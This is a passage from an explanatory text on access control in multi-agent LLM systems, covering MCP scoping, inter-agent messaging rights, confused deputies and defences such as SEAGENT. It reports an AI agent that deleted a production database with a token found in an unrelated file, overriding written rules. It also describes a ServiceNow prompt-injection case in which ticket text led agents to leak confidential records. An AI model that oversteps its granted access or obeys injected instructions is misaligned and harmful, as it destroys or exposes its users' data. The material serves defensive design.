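According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names. The agent used it in a single shell command, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS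 could restore was three months old.

Railway confirmed the main point in *Undoable deletes* (2026), which describes a "long-lived account-scoped token" that the agent had found on a developer's machine. Crane says that the company did not know the token could delete volumes and that Railway did not warn it when issuing the token.

Crane also writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, which seems slightly too strong. In The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a writer who tried the tokens found a handful of scopes, the narrowest of which allowed any operation within a single environment. So PocketOS could have used a narrower token, but if the domain names belonged to the production system, even the narrowest token for managing them could have deleted production volumes.

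The agent could use this token without having been granted it, because it had a shell and could read files. A designer working out what an agent can do therefore has to count every credential in every file it can open as one of its tools, even if the grant doesn't list it. PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, and when asked afterwards, the agent listed the ones it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation without access to the cause, but it does suggest that the rules were in the agent's input and did not stop it.

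Railway has since changed its API so that volumes deleted through it can be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already could. This makes mistaken deletions easier to undo, but every token that could delete volumes still can. According to daily.dev's summary of *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the company recovered the data and is working on how users set the scope of tokens.

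### How the Model Context Protocol scopes access

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools. A service runs an MCP server that offers a list of tools, and a client in the harness calls them. The November 2025 version of the MCP specification makes authorisation optional. For servers that the client reaches over the web, the specification bases authorisation on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password.

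The client first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the call, responds with where to get a token, and can list the scopes needed (labelled pieces of access, such as "read files"). The user approves, and the client receives a token issued for that server. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the agent later tries something that needs more access, the server can reject the request and identify the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve it. This lets an agent start with little access and get more only when a task requires it.

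But each server decides what its scopes mean, and the protocol allows a service to offer one scope that covers both changing a domain name and deleting a database. Crane complained that Railway's own MCP server used the same authorisation model as the token in his case. According to daily.dev, the server uses short-lived tokens, which limit how long a stolen token works but not what it can do during that time.

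A server can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the specification tells clients not to trust these labels unless they trust the server. A label doesn't restrict what the tool can do, just as naming a subagent "no-writes" doesn't prevent it from writing.

This OAuth procedure has two gaps that matter for teams of agents. First, MCP servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the client don't use it. They usually take their credentials from the machine's settings, much as the PocketOS agent took its token from a file. Second, an OAuth token represents a user's consent to a client program and has no standard place for the role of the agent inside that program. If the coder and the publisher share one client and one token, the service can't distinguish them, so the harness has to obtain a separate token for each or enforce their different permissions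 itself.

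## Permission to send messages to other agents

The table for the four-agent team has a single "May message" column, and an entry there, like "shell" in the tools column, can mean several things. If the researcher may message the coder, it is unclear whether the researcher can also look up which other agents exist, whether it sees the coder's replies to everyone else, and whether the coder should do what the researcher's message asks.

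### Five rights inside "may communicate"

A designer can grant or withhold at least five rights separately.

| Right | What it lets an agent do | How the harness can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Find out which other agents exist and what they can do | Leave agents out of the directory it sees |
| Send | Put text into another agent's input | Refuse to deliver the message |
| Read | See what other agents say, including to one another | Deliver each message only to its recipients |
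| Speak next | Take the next turn in a conversation | Choose the next speaker from a fixed list |
| Instruct | Have its message treated as an instruction | Only partly: label the sender and limit what a message can set off |

An agent can have some of these rights without the others. For example, the publisher could be allowed to read every message between the researcher and the coder but not to reply. An agent that can't discover the publisher may still be able to message it if it learns the publisher's name from another agent's message.

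The harness controls the first four rights by controlling turns and deliveries. It has less control over the fifth because, as with prompt injection, labeling a message doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore its instructions. But the harness can still limit what a message can cause. For example, it can accept approval for a payment only when a person clicks a button, so an agent can't approve the payment by writing "the user has approved this."

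### AutoGen's group chat limits turns, not readers

In AutoGen's group chat, one of these rights is easily mistaken for another. *GroupChat*, from AG2 (an offshoot of AutoGen that carried on its original design), describes the process. A manager picks an agent to speak, using a language model by default. The agent sends its message to the manager, which broadcasts it to all the other agents and then picks again.

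A developer can limit which agents may speak next with a transition dictionary, which maps each agent to those that may follow it or to those that may not. Without a dictionary, any agent may follow any other. AG2's *FSM Group Chat* presents the feature as a way to avoid wasted computation and poor results in large groups, and doesn't mention secrecy.

In an example from AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows*, nine players in three teams each hold a number of chocolates that nobody else knows, and the three team leaders have to work out the total. The players' instructions contain the same rule about teams and leaders as the AutoGen notebook described earlier, and here the dictionary matches it. The turn can pass from each player to either teammate (18 transitions) and from each leader to either of the other leaders (six more), so 24 of the 72 possible ordered pairs are permitted.

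The dictionary doesn't change the broadcast, so every player can still read every other player's messages (all 72 pairs). When player A1 tells its leader how many chocolates it has, all eight other players receive the number. A1 could also address C2, a member of another team, by name. C2 couldn't speak immediately afterwards, but it would have the message in its input and could act on it when its turn came. This is harmless in a counting game, but if A1 held a password, the dictionary wouldn't keep it within the team.

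The manager uses a description of each agent to choose speakers, but the agents themselves get these descriptions only if the developer turns on a separate setting, `send_introductions`.

### What replaced it

Microsoft rebuilt AutoGen for version 0.4. According to Microsoft (2025), new team classes such as RoundRobinGroupChat, in which agents take turns in order, and SelectorGroupChat cover everything the old group chat could do. A later experimental class, GraphFlow, lets a developer specify the permitted order of work as a graph. Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* states that this graph doesn't control which messages an agent receives, and that every agent receives all of them by default.

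In Microsoft's own example, a writer's draft goes to two editors, one for grammar and one for style, and then to a final reviewer. The editors are supposed to work independently, and no edge joins them, but the style editor had very probably read the grammar editor's reply before making its own edit. In the printed record, the grammar editor's input is 144 tokens (word fragments) long and its reply is 113. The style editor's input is 263 tokens long, 119 more than the grammar editor's input, which is almost exactly what the grammar editor's reply would add.

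To prevent this, a developer has to add message filters, which Microsoft calls the message graph. In another example, an analyst receives only the researcher's last message, and a presenter only the analyst's. Microsoft recommends filters to keep agents focused and reduce invented facts, but they also limit which messages each agent can read. In the company's newer Agent Framework, one graph controls more of what each agent receives. Microsoft's *Edges* defines an edge as a path along which messages flow, much as Talebirad and Nadiri did in 2023.

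AG2 no longer develops its old group chat beyond maintenance. Version 1.0 uses a central hub, and AG2 (2026) says that this hub, rather than the agents' own code, enforces the order of turns. The hub also keeps a registry through which agents can find each other by capability. AG2 lists separate rules for each agent, covering access, how often it may send and what its inbox accepts. AG2 also says that the hub records each message in its channel's log before passing it on. Developers can therefore control discovery, sending and turns separately, and check the log afterwards.

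### Messaging in Claude Code

Claude Code has no shared conversation of this kind. A subagent normally starts with its own instructions and a task, and returns a report to its parent. It can message other agents only with the SendMessage tool.

According to Anthropic, a subagent with the SendMessage tool receives a roster of the main conversation and every other named agent, but only if at least one other agent has a name. The roster is a snapshot from when the subagent starts, so it omits agents named later. A second tool, ListAgents, finds agents on request, but subagents running in the background don't get it. These subagents may therefore be able to send messages but have only an outdated list of recipients.

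A message from another agent also restarts a subagent that has finished its task, with the subagent's earlier conversation intact.

#### When a denylist can't remove messaging

Claude Code also has agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default. One session leads, and the others, its teammates, can all message one another by name. A user can base a teammate on the same role file that defines a subagent, with the same allowlist and denylist of tools. For teammates that run inside the lead's terminal, which is the default, the denylist doesn't work on messaging. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says that SendMessage stays available even if the denylist names it. The formula for a subagent's tools then needs another term:

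granted = (T ∩ (P \ D)) ∪ M

where P, D and T are the pool, the denylist and the allowlist as before, and M is the set of tools that Claude Code adds afterwards. M contains SendMessage and, in some sessions, the tools for a shared task list. Since the harness adds M last, nothing in the role file can take it away.

This makes sense for a team, whose members would have trouble coordinating without messages. But it can surprise a user who wrote the role for an isolated subagent. When agent teams are switched on, Claude may name a subagent without being asked, and a subagent it names from the main conversation usually starts as a teammate. Whether an agent has SendMessage can therefore vary even when the role file stays the same.

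A user can still deny SendMessage in Claude Code's settings. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* warns that this also removes messaging to subagents and teammates, because all messaging uses the same tool. Denying the tool therefore suits a user who wants no messaging, but not one who wants to stop only a single role from sending messages.

#### What a message can authorise

When a subagent reports to its parent, Claude Code adds a header that labels any instructions or claims of approval in the report as the subagent's own words, with no authority from the user. Claude Code also scans the report for text that imitates its own system messages. If it finds any, it adds a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text, and it may put a warning line at the top of the report. It doesn't delete anything or judge whether the text is malicious.

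The header and the warning are only text for a model to read. Permission prompts, which Claude Code shows the user before certain actions, have a stronger limit because no agent's message counts as an answer to them. If text on a web page leads the researcher to report "the user has approved the deployment", the parent might believe it and request the deployment, but the request would still go through the usual permission checks. If those checks would allow the deployment anyway, the header is the only protection.

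Authority also depends on who is writing to whom. A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal directions for its task, and acts on them within its own permissions. The coordinator in the four-agent team needs the right to direct other agents because its job is to assign work. The researcher only needs to inform the coder, but the coder receives both directions and information as text.

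Claude Code handles messages between a user's separate sessions more strictly, and lets the receiving session accept, hold or refuse them. If the user hasn't chosen a setting, the default depends on whether each session normally asks permission before acting. A session that skips those prompts holds incoming messages until a person approves them, unless the sender has identified itself as skipping them too. The sessions that could do the most damage are therefore the hardest to reach from sessions that do ask permission. Claude Code also drops identical repeats and limits how fast one sender's messages arrive, which stops two sessions from messaging each other forever.

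### Shared files, memories and message boards

An agent can send text to another without a messaging tool by writing something the other will read. The shared databases and message boards in Talebirad and Nadiri's model work this way, so two agents with no edge between them can exchange text if both have an edge to the same plugin.

Claude Code agents can communicate without the SendMessage tool. Agent teams share a task list, and a task's description can carry any text a message could. Each agent's mailbox is also a file on the user's machine. Anthropic describes a check on the format of entries but not on who wrote them, so an agent with a shell might be able to post a message without SendMessage unless some other rule protects the folder. Teammates can also read the team's configuration file to find out who the other members are.

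A user can give a Claude Code subagent a memory folder that lasts between conversations. Claude Code copies the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the folder's main file, whichever is shorter, into the subagent's opening instructions. If an injected sentence gets into that file, it comes back in later runs, in a more trusted position than a message would have. Anthropic recommends keeping this memory with the project by default, so that colleagues can share it through version control. The sentence could therefore reach the agents of people who never visited the web page it came from.

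A shared file also loses information about who wrote what, which a message usually keeps. The harness can label each message with its sender. Unless it also records who wrote each part of a file, an agent reading the file can't tell whether a sentence came from the coordinator or from a web page that the researcher copied.

#### Adding a shared folder to the four-agent team

The original table permits direct messages for eight of the twelve ordered pairs of sender and recipient among the four agents. In the other four pairs, the sender can still get text to the recipient if another agent relays it. The next table shows what happens to these four pairs when the company adds a shared folder, either one that only the researcher can write to and only the publisher can read, or one that every agent can read and write to.

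| From and to | No folder | Researcher writes, publisher reads | Open to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to publisher | through the coder or coordinator | direct | direct |
| Coder to researcher | through the coordinator | through the coordinator | direct |
| Publisher to researcher | through the coordinator | through the coordinator | direct |
| Publisher to coder | through the coordinator | through the coordinator | direct |

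More generally, the folder lets every agent that can write to it send information to every other agent that can read it. If four agents can do both, the folder connects all twelve sender-receiver pairs, and the "May message" column no longer limits who can reach whom.

Even before the company adds a folder, text from any agent can reach any other in at most two steps, because every agent exchanges messages with the coordinator. The one-way channels therefore hold only if the coordinator doesn't pass free text along. If the harness lets it forward only fixed fields, such as a task number and a status, free text from the other three agents can flow only from researcher to coder to publisher, never back. A folder open to all agents would remove that restriction without changing the "May message" column.

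The shape of the graph also affects how likely injected text is to arrive. Suppose the researcher copies a malicious line into a report for the coder and the coordinator, and each of them has a 20% chance of repeating it to the publisher. If those chances are independent, the line reaches the publisher in

1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 36%

of such cases. If the publisher reads the researcher's report straight from a folder, the line reaches it every time. The 20% is an invented figure, and two agents running the same model may well react alike, which would bring the result closer to 20% than to 36%. Receiving the line is also not the same as obeying it. But each relay gives an agent a chance to leave the line out, and the folder removes that chance. A group chat removes it for everyone at once, since a single broadcast puts the line in front of every member.

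### ServiceNow's agents that enlist one another

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a case involving Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow's business software, which companies use for work such as help-desk tickets. The case combined a shared record with the right to discover other agents. Now Assist agents can call on each other even if no developer has put them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another that can.

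This required three conditions, all of which held by default. The language model had to support discovery, and both available models did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that an administrator deployed to the same place, such as its standard chat assistant. Each agent had to be marked as discoverable, which happened when somebody published it.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and summarised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Only an administrator had access to either agent. Costello then created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to file a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of another,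 confidential ticket into this one. If it couldn't, it was allowed to look for other agents that could.

When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, the confidential text appeared in the ordinary user's own ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. This was also a confused deputy attack, because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to send data out by email.

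The attacker used the ticket both to deliver the instructions and to receive the stolen text, so they never needed permission to message an agent. The injected text also did not have to name the second agent. The ticket reader's job was to read and summarise, but the default settings also gave it access to a service that would find a more powerful agent for it.

According to Costello, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated the documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reported the same reply, and neither account mentions a change to the defaults. The agents did what their settings allowed, and administrators could have changed those settings. But an administrator who publishes two agents to the same chat assistant hasn't necessarily decided that one may enlist the other, and Costello found that users often didn't realise the agents had been grouped.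 Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default, one agent could not have enlisted the other until someone had decided to allow it.

The case is a demonstration, with no figure for how often the attack succeeds and no report of a real victim. AppOmni also had a commercial interest, since it announced a product that month to block such attacks on ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025), but its main advice doesn't require the product. Costello recommends requiring a person's approval before powerful tools run, and dividing agents into teams that each contain only the agents needed for one kind of task. If the ticket reader had been on a team without the records agent, the Orchestrator couldn't have found that agent, whatever the ticket contained.

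## How tool and message permissions combine

In the four-agent team, the researcher's only tool is web search, which looks safe. It may also message the coder, which looks reasonable, since the coder has to learn about the flaw from someone. Together, these permissions could allow the author of a web page to influence what the company deploys. The argument has three premises:

1. The researcher may message the coder, and the coder may message the publisher.
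2. The publisher has a deploy tool, which the researcher lacks.
3. The coder and the publisher do what the messages they receive ask.

If all three are true, the researcher can cause a deployment, so it effectively has the deploy tool. The harness checks each action and allows it, because every agent uses only the permissions in its own row of the table.

In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They point out that the harm an attack can do depends on both which agents the attacker can reach and what authority the attacker can gain through them. They also warn that a failure in a team of agents isn't necessarily caused by their working together. Their test is to remove the connection between the agents and see whether the failure remains. The ServiceNow attack would probably not work without that connection, since the ticket reader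 had to use another agent to change a record.

### Calculating effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are everything it can bring about, directly or through other agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a formula for the worst case. Leaving out a threshold that Parisel uses to ignore low-risk connections, it is

E(a) = ⋃ P(b), over every agent b that a can reach

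where P(b) is the set of actions b may take itself, and a counts as reaching itself. To calculate E for the researcher, start with web search. The researcher may message the coder, so add files and shell. The coder may message the publisher, so add email and deploy. That is already every tool in the system.

The table shows the result for all four agents. In the last column, the coordinator forwards only fixed fields, so it can't relay free text.

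| Agent | Tools granted | Tools in effect | Tools in effect, coordinator forwards fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | none | all five | all five |
| Researcher | web search | all five | all five |
| Coder | files, shell | all five | files, shell, email, deploy |
| Publisher | email, deploy | all five | email, deploy |

Parisel would be stricter and treat every direct channel as two-way, because a reply or returned file can carry an injection back to the sender. Every entry in the last column would then also be "all five".

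Finding which agents can reach which others takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of agents, so a computer can easily repeat the calculation whenever someone changes a permission. The same method finds indirect ways to halt an agent. For example, the researcher may message the coordinator, which can halt the publisher.

A list of reachable tools can still understate the danger, because some harms need two tools together. The coder can read the company's source code but can't email it, and the publisher can send email but can't open the files. If the coder pastes a file into a message to the publisher, the publisher can email the code to a stranger.

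Parisel calls the formula a conservative abstraction. It doesn't predict that any message will succeed. Whether the researcher can actually cause a deployment depends on the premises.

### Would a careful receiver break the chain?

The first premise is easy to satisfy, since a shared folder or a third agent can replace a missing channel. The second premise needs a qualification, because the researcher gains only what the publisher's tool can do. If the harness lets the publisher deploy only versions that have passed their tests, the researcher can't get an untested version deployed either.

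Many developers would have to add such limits themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. A check against a fixed list of accounts blocked the same call.

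The third premise is the most doubtful, because a receiver might refuse a suspicious request. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* with teams built in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. When a user directly asked them to run malicious code, teams using GPT-4o never did. When the attack came from a web page and passed between agents as an ordinary-looking error report, they ran the code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the setup. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code, so another agent wrote it and a third ran it.

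*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found that all 18 models tested would carry out a harmful request from another agent, including some that had refused the same request from a user or a retrieved document.

Those models are from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones are more careful. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models claims that would justify a protected action, such as a payment. When the claim was false and unsigned, Llama 4 Maverick chose the action in 98.3% of trials, Nemotron 3 Super in 50.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

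But in a separate test, Claude was 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim when it came from a verified sender with delegated authority. The increase was similar for true claims, which Claude couldn't distinguish from false ones because it saw the same message either way.

The coder has the same problem. Its job is to use the researcher's reports, and a good report might contain the sentence "version 4.2 of the library fixes the flaw". If a malicious page supplied that sentence, the message could still look normal. A careful receiver makes the attack less likely to succeed, especially when the request is odd, but the researcher's effective permissions still include the deploy tool. By the test used earlier for roles, the receiver's caution is an instruction rather than an enforced limit.

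### Hardy's confused deputy

Computer scientists call a component in the publisher's position a confused deputy, meaning that it has permissions and someone who lacks them gets it to use them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

A compiler at Tymshare had permission to write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

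According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to state which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file without already having that capability.

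Definitions for LLM agents vary in breadth. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) covers only cases in which the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who started the task is not, as when an employee gets an agent to list everyone's salaries. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers any case in which injected text makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker. If the administrator who started the task in the ServiceNow case was entitled to read both tickets, the case fits only the broader definition. The difference matters for remedies, because in that case checking the user's permissions would not have stopped the attack.

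### SEAGENT's definition of privilege escalation

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, designed SEAGENT to stop confused deputy attacks along with several kinds of prompt injection. They start from a very broad definition. Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions that will fulfil a user's request q. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ such that

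τ ∉ T(q)

Actions include tool calls and messages, along with their contents. The publisher may send email, but emailing someone the task doesn't require it to contact is an escalation.

Usually nobody knows T(q) in advance. Ji and colleagues assume an oracle that defines it and acknowledge that this makes defence hard. T(q) is hard to know partly because a request may have several good solutions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources and disclose different information. For example, the publisher could announce a fix to every customer, or look up the affected customers and write only to them. The first plan sends more email, while the second needs access to customer records, so neither is clearly the smaller set. The necessary actions can also depend on what the agents find. The coder can't determine which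 files it must change until it has located the flaw.

Taken literally, the definition also counts an unnecessary web search as an escalation. SEAGENT looks for information flows described as dangerous in a written policy, rather than trying to calculate T(q).

#### The smart lock

Ji and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a home-automation system. The user installs a search agent from an outside source, unaware that its instructions are malicious. The agent can search the web but has no tool for the front door. When the user asks for a search, the agent broadcasts a request to unlock the door, and a trusted smart-lock agent unlocks it.

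The same thing can happen if the search agent is honest but reads a web page that contains an injected request. Ji and colleagues report that the attacks also worked on standard AutoGen and on a system in which agents message each other directly.

#### The graph and the labels

SEAGENT records each round of work as a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, with arrows showing where information has passed from one to another. In the lock example, the first arrow goes from the user to the search agent, and the second from the search agent to the lock agent. When the lock agent requests the unlock tool, SEAGENT adds it to the graph and checks the whole path before the tool runs.

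The developer labels each tool with five properties: what it acts on (local, external or physical); whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive it is; whether its output might contain malicious text; and whether that output is personal. Each agent has one label, "trusted" or, if nobody has verified it, "unfiltered". Databases have labels for trustworthiness and privacy.

The policy that stops the lock attack has three lines:

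```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

The first line gives the response, which can be to deny the action, allow it or ask the user. The second describes a path from an agent A, through anything, to a tool B. The third limits the policy to cases where A is unverified and B is more than slightly sensitive. The search agent is unverified and the unlock tool is highly sensitive, so SEAGENT blocks the call.

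The asterisk may stand for exactly one point in a path, because the published matching algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of points. If so, the policy fits the lock example but would miss a path with two agents in the middle. Ji and colleagues intend the asterisk to cover indirect paths, so their software may be more general than the published algorithm.

SEAGENT tries the most specific policies first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the action, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's default and Progent's are to deny it. Allowing by default leaves open any dangerous path that nobody thought of, but it also makes SEAGENT easier to install, since a developer can begin with a few policies and leave everything else working.

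Another policy blocks moderately or highly sensitive write and execute actions if they follow from unfiltered outside content. If it covered longer paths, it could stop the four-agent team from doing its job, because the coder's repair is supposed to follow from what the researcher found on the web. The company would then have to change the response from "deny" to "ask" or write an exception.

### How well SEAGENT worked

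Ji and colleagues compared SEAGENT with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps applications apart. They tested attacks using two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent. They tested ordinary work using API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. OpenAI's o1 model proposed the tool labels, and people corrected them.

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
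|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| Correct tool use, one-tool tasks | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool use, two-tool tasks | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool use, three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
| False alarms, one-tool tasks | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| False alarms, two-tool tasks | – | 18.3% | 0% |
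| False alarms, three or more tools | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |

Ji and colleagues summarise IsolateGPT's disadvantage as up to 34% lower task success and up to 20% false alarms. The 34% matches its gap to SEAGENT on two-tool tasks, measured in percentage points. Its gap to the undefended agent is larger, at 42 points. The 20% is the table's 18.3%, rounded up.

SEAGENT raised only two false alarms. Both times, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which carried the "unfiltered" label, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these alarms but also exempt a site that anyone can edit.

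The results in the table come from SEAGENT without its memory component, which carries selected information from one round to the next. In a separate test with memory on, average correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% for the undefended agent. On two-tool tasks, correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, though Ji and colleagues call the average drop modest.

IsolateGPT did much better in its developers' tests than in Ji and colleagues'. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) gave each application its own language model and routed all contact between applications through a central hub, with the user's permission. They found no loss of functionality, and about three quarters of requests took less than 30% longer. In Ji and colleagues' tests, IsolateGPT took at least twice as long as the undefended agent. Wu and colleagues used LangChain's benchmarks, which Ji and colleagues consider too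 small and simple, so the choice of tasks may explain at least part of the disagreement.

The evidence for SEAGENT is thinnest for teams of agents. The 0% figures are for prompt injection and poisoned databases. For confused deputies, Ji and colleagues give only the lock example, because they found no large benchmark. They also tested teams of nine travel agents and five mortgage agents, which reached about as many goals with SEAGENT as without it, or more. But because a language model simulated the tools, there was nothing definite to label. The test therefore ran without labels or policies, so it can't measure how often SEAGENT would block legitimate teamwork.

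SEAGENT also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, that an attacker can't interfere with the running software, and that agents exceed their task only when someone's malicious text prompts them to. The labels must be correct as well. People and the o1 model agreed closely on them overall (a kappa of 0.95), but less closely on sensitivity (0.77), which several of the policies rely on. For example, o1 gave a low sensitivity rating to a tool for opening web pages, while people rated it as moderately sensitive because it could lead to a phishing site.

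### Four ways to break the chain

#### Cut the channel

A designer can undermine the first premise by removing the coder's right to message the publisher. If the coordinator forwards only fixed fields, this reduces the researcher's effective tools from five to three: web search, files and shell. The researcher can then no longer choose when the publisher deploys or what the publisher tells customers.

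But the publisher still deploys the coder's work. If a false report led the coder to add a malicious library, the new version contains it even though no message reached the publisher. Cutting the message channel therefore protects the email tool better than it protects the deployed software.

Rerouting messages is a weaker measure. Zhu and colleagues made 27 comparisons in which they varied the route but kept the final message the same. None showed a clear change of ten percentage points or more in how often agents acted.

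#### Use only shared permissions

Under this rule, an agent that acts on a request may do only what both it and the requester may do:

allowed = P(requester) ∩ P(receiver)

Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with the requester would have protected Tymshare's billing file, provided the compiler applied this rule to the user's output and not to its own statistics. The rule is usually too strict between specialised agents, though. The researcher has web search and the coder has files and a shell, so they share no permissions and the coder couldn't use any of its tools for the researcher.

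The rule works better between a person and an agent. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* holds that the agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own higher ones. ServiceNow's agents already did roughly this by default, but the user in that attack was an administrator. To stop the attack, the system would have had to apply the permissions of whoever wrote the ticket.

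Another option is to pass on permission for a single job, as with Hardy's capabilities. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes tokens whose permissions agents can narrow each time they delegate. The person running the four-agent team could issue a token for deploying one version, and the coordinator would pass that token to the publisher. A message from the researcher would then have no effect without a token. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that the system should be able to trace the authority at every step back to a person's grant.

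#### Track where information came from

In SEAGENT, Fides and CaMeL, the harness checks whether untrusted material could have influenced an action, so it does not rely on the receiver to notice a bad request. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Fides and CaMeL in its survey of such systems. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, provides a theoretical basis for this check. It gives the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the integrity of information flows.

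Tracking is harder with language models than in ordinary software, where a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read, so the attacker's words may disappear while their influence remains. A harness can mark everything an agent writes after it reads a web page, but this blocks harmless work, as in the Wikipedia cases. It can instead use a model to judge which inputs influenced which outputs. *SafeFlow* (2026) does this for parts of its analysis and acknowledges that its decisions may differ between runs.

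Fixing an agent's plan in advance gives partial protection against injected messages. CaMeL sets the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material. Ji and colleagues report that an injected message couldn't change that sequence but could change whom the agent let into the house.

#### Ask a person

A user can stop a request that every agent has accepted. SEAGENT can show the user the path that triggered a policy, and it blocks the action unless the user allows it. The user can also choose to always allow that pattern, so one hasty answer can create a permanent exception.

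Approval settings need checking too. ServiceNow lets administrators require supervision for particular tools, but AppOmni describes a system-wide property, off by default, that overrides those requirements. When the property is on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools without supervision.

Software can verify that an approval is genuine, but not that the approver knew the facts. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, Nemotron and Llama requested protected actions in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials in which the proof of approval was invalid. The tool checked the proofs itself and carried out none of those requests. But when an authorised signer was compromised and approved a false claim, the proof was valid and the action could go through. Requiring two of three people to sign would force an attacker to compromise two of them, although one false report might still mislead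 both. In the four-agent team, whoever approves a deployment should therefore see the changed code and the web pages behind it, as well as the publisher's summary.

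## Permission to create agents

Permission to create agents differs from tool and message permissions because it lets an agent add rows to the access matrix. In the four-agent team, only the coordinator has this permission, and the table lists it simply as "yes". If the coordinator halts a coder that keeps making mistakes, it can create another. But the table doesn't specify whether the new coder gets a shell, whether it may create its own helpers, or whose budget covers them.

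### Seven parts of the right to create

A designer can limit creation in at least seven ways. The last column gives one possible limit of each kind for the coordinator.

| Part | What it settles | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Which roles new agents may have | Researchers and coders, but no publishers |
| Number | How many agents it may create | Three at once, ten in total |
| Depth | Whether new agents may create others | They may not |
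| Permissions | What goes into a new agent's row | At most web search, files and shell |
| Memory | How much of the creator's conversation a new agent receives | The task description only |
| Lifetime | When a new agent ends | When it delivers its report |
| Budget | Whose allowance it spends | The coordinator's |

The yes-or-no entry C in the 2023 model can't represent any of these limits. But Talebirad and Nadiri warn that agents could multiply until the system runs out of resources. They propose a monitor that tracks computing use and can stop further creation when use nears a set threshold, and they add a rule about permissions.

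### Attenuation

That rule is attenuation, under which a delegate receives no more permission than the delegator holds. If agent p creates agent c, then

G(c) ⊆ G(p)

where G(a) is the grant of agent a. JADE's security model already had this rule, and Talebirad and Nadiri stated it for LLM agents, adding a connection from each new agent back to its creator.

If every creation follows the formula and grants never change afterwards, no agent in the tree can hold a permission that the root (the agent at the top) lacks. The proof is by induction on depth, the number of creations between the root and an agent.

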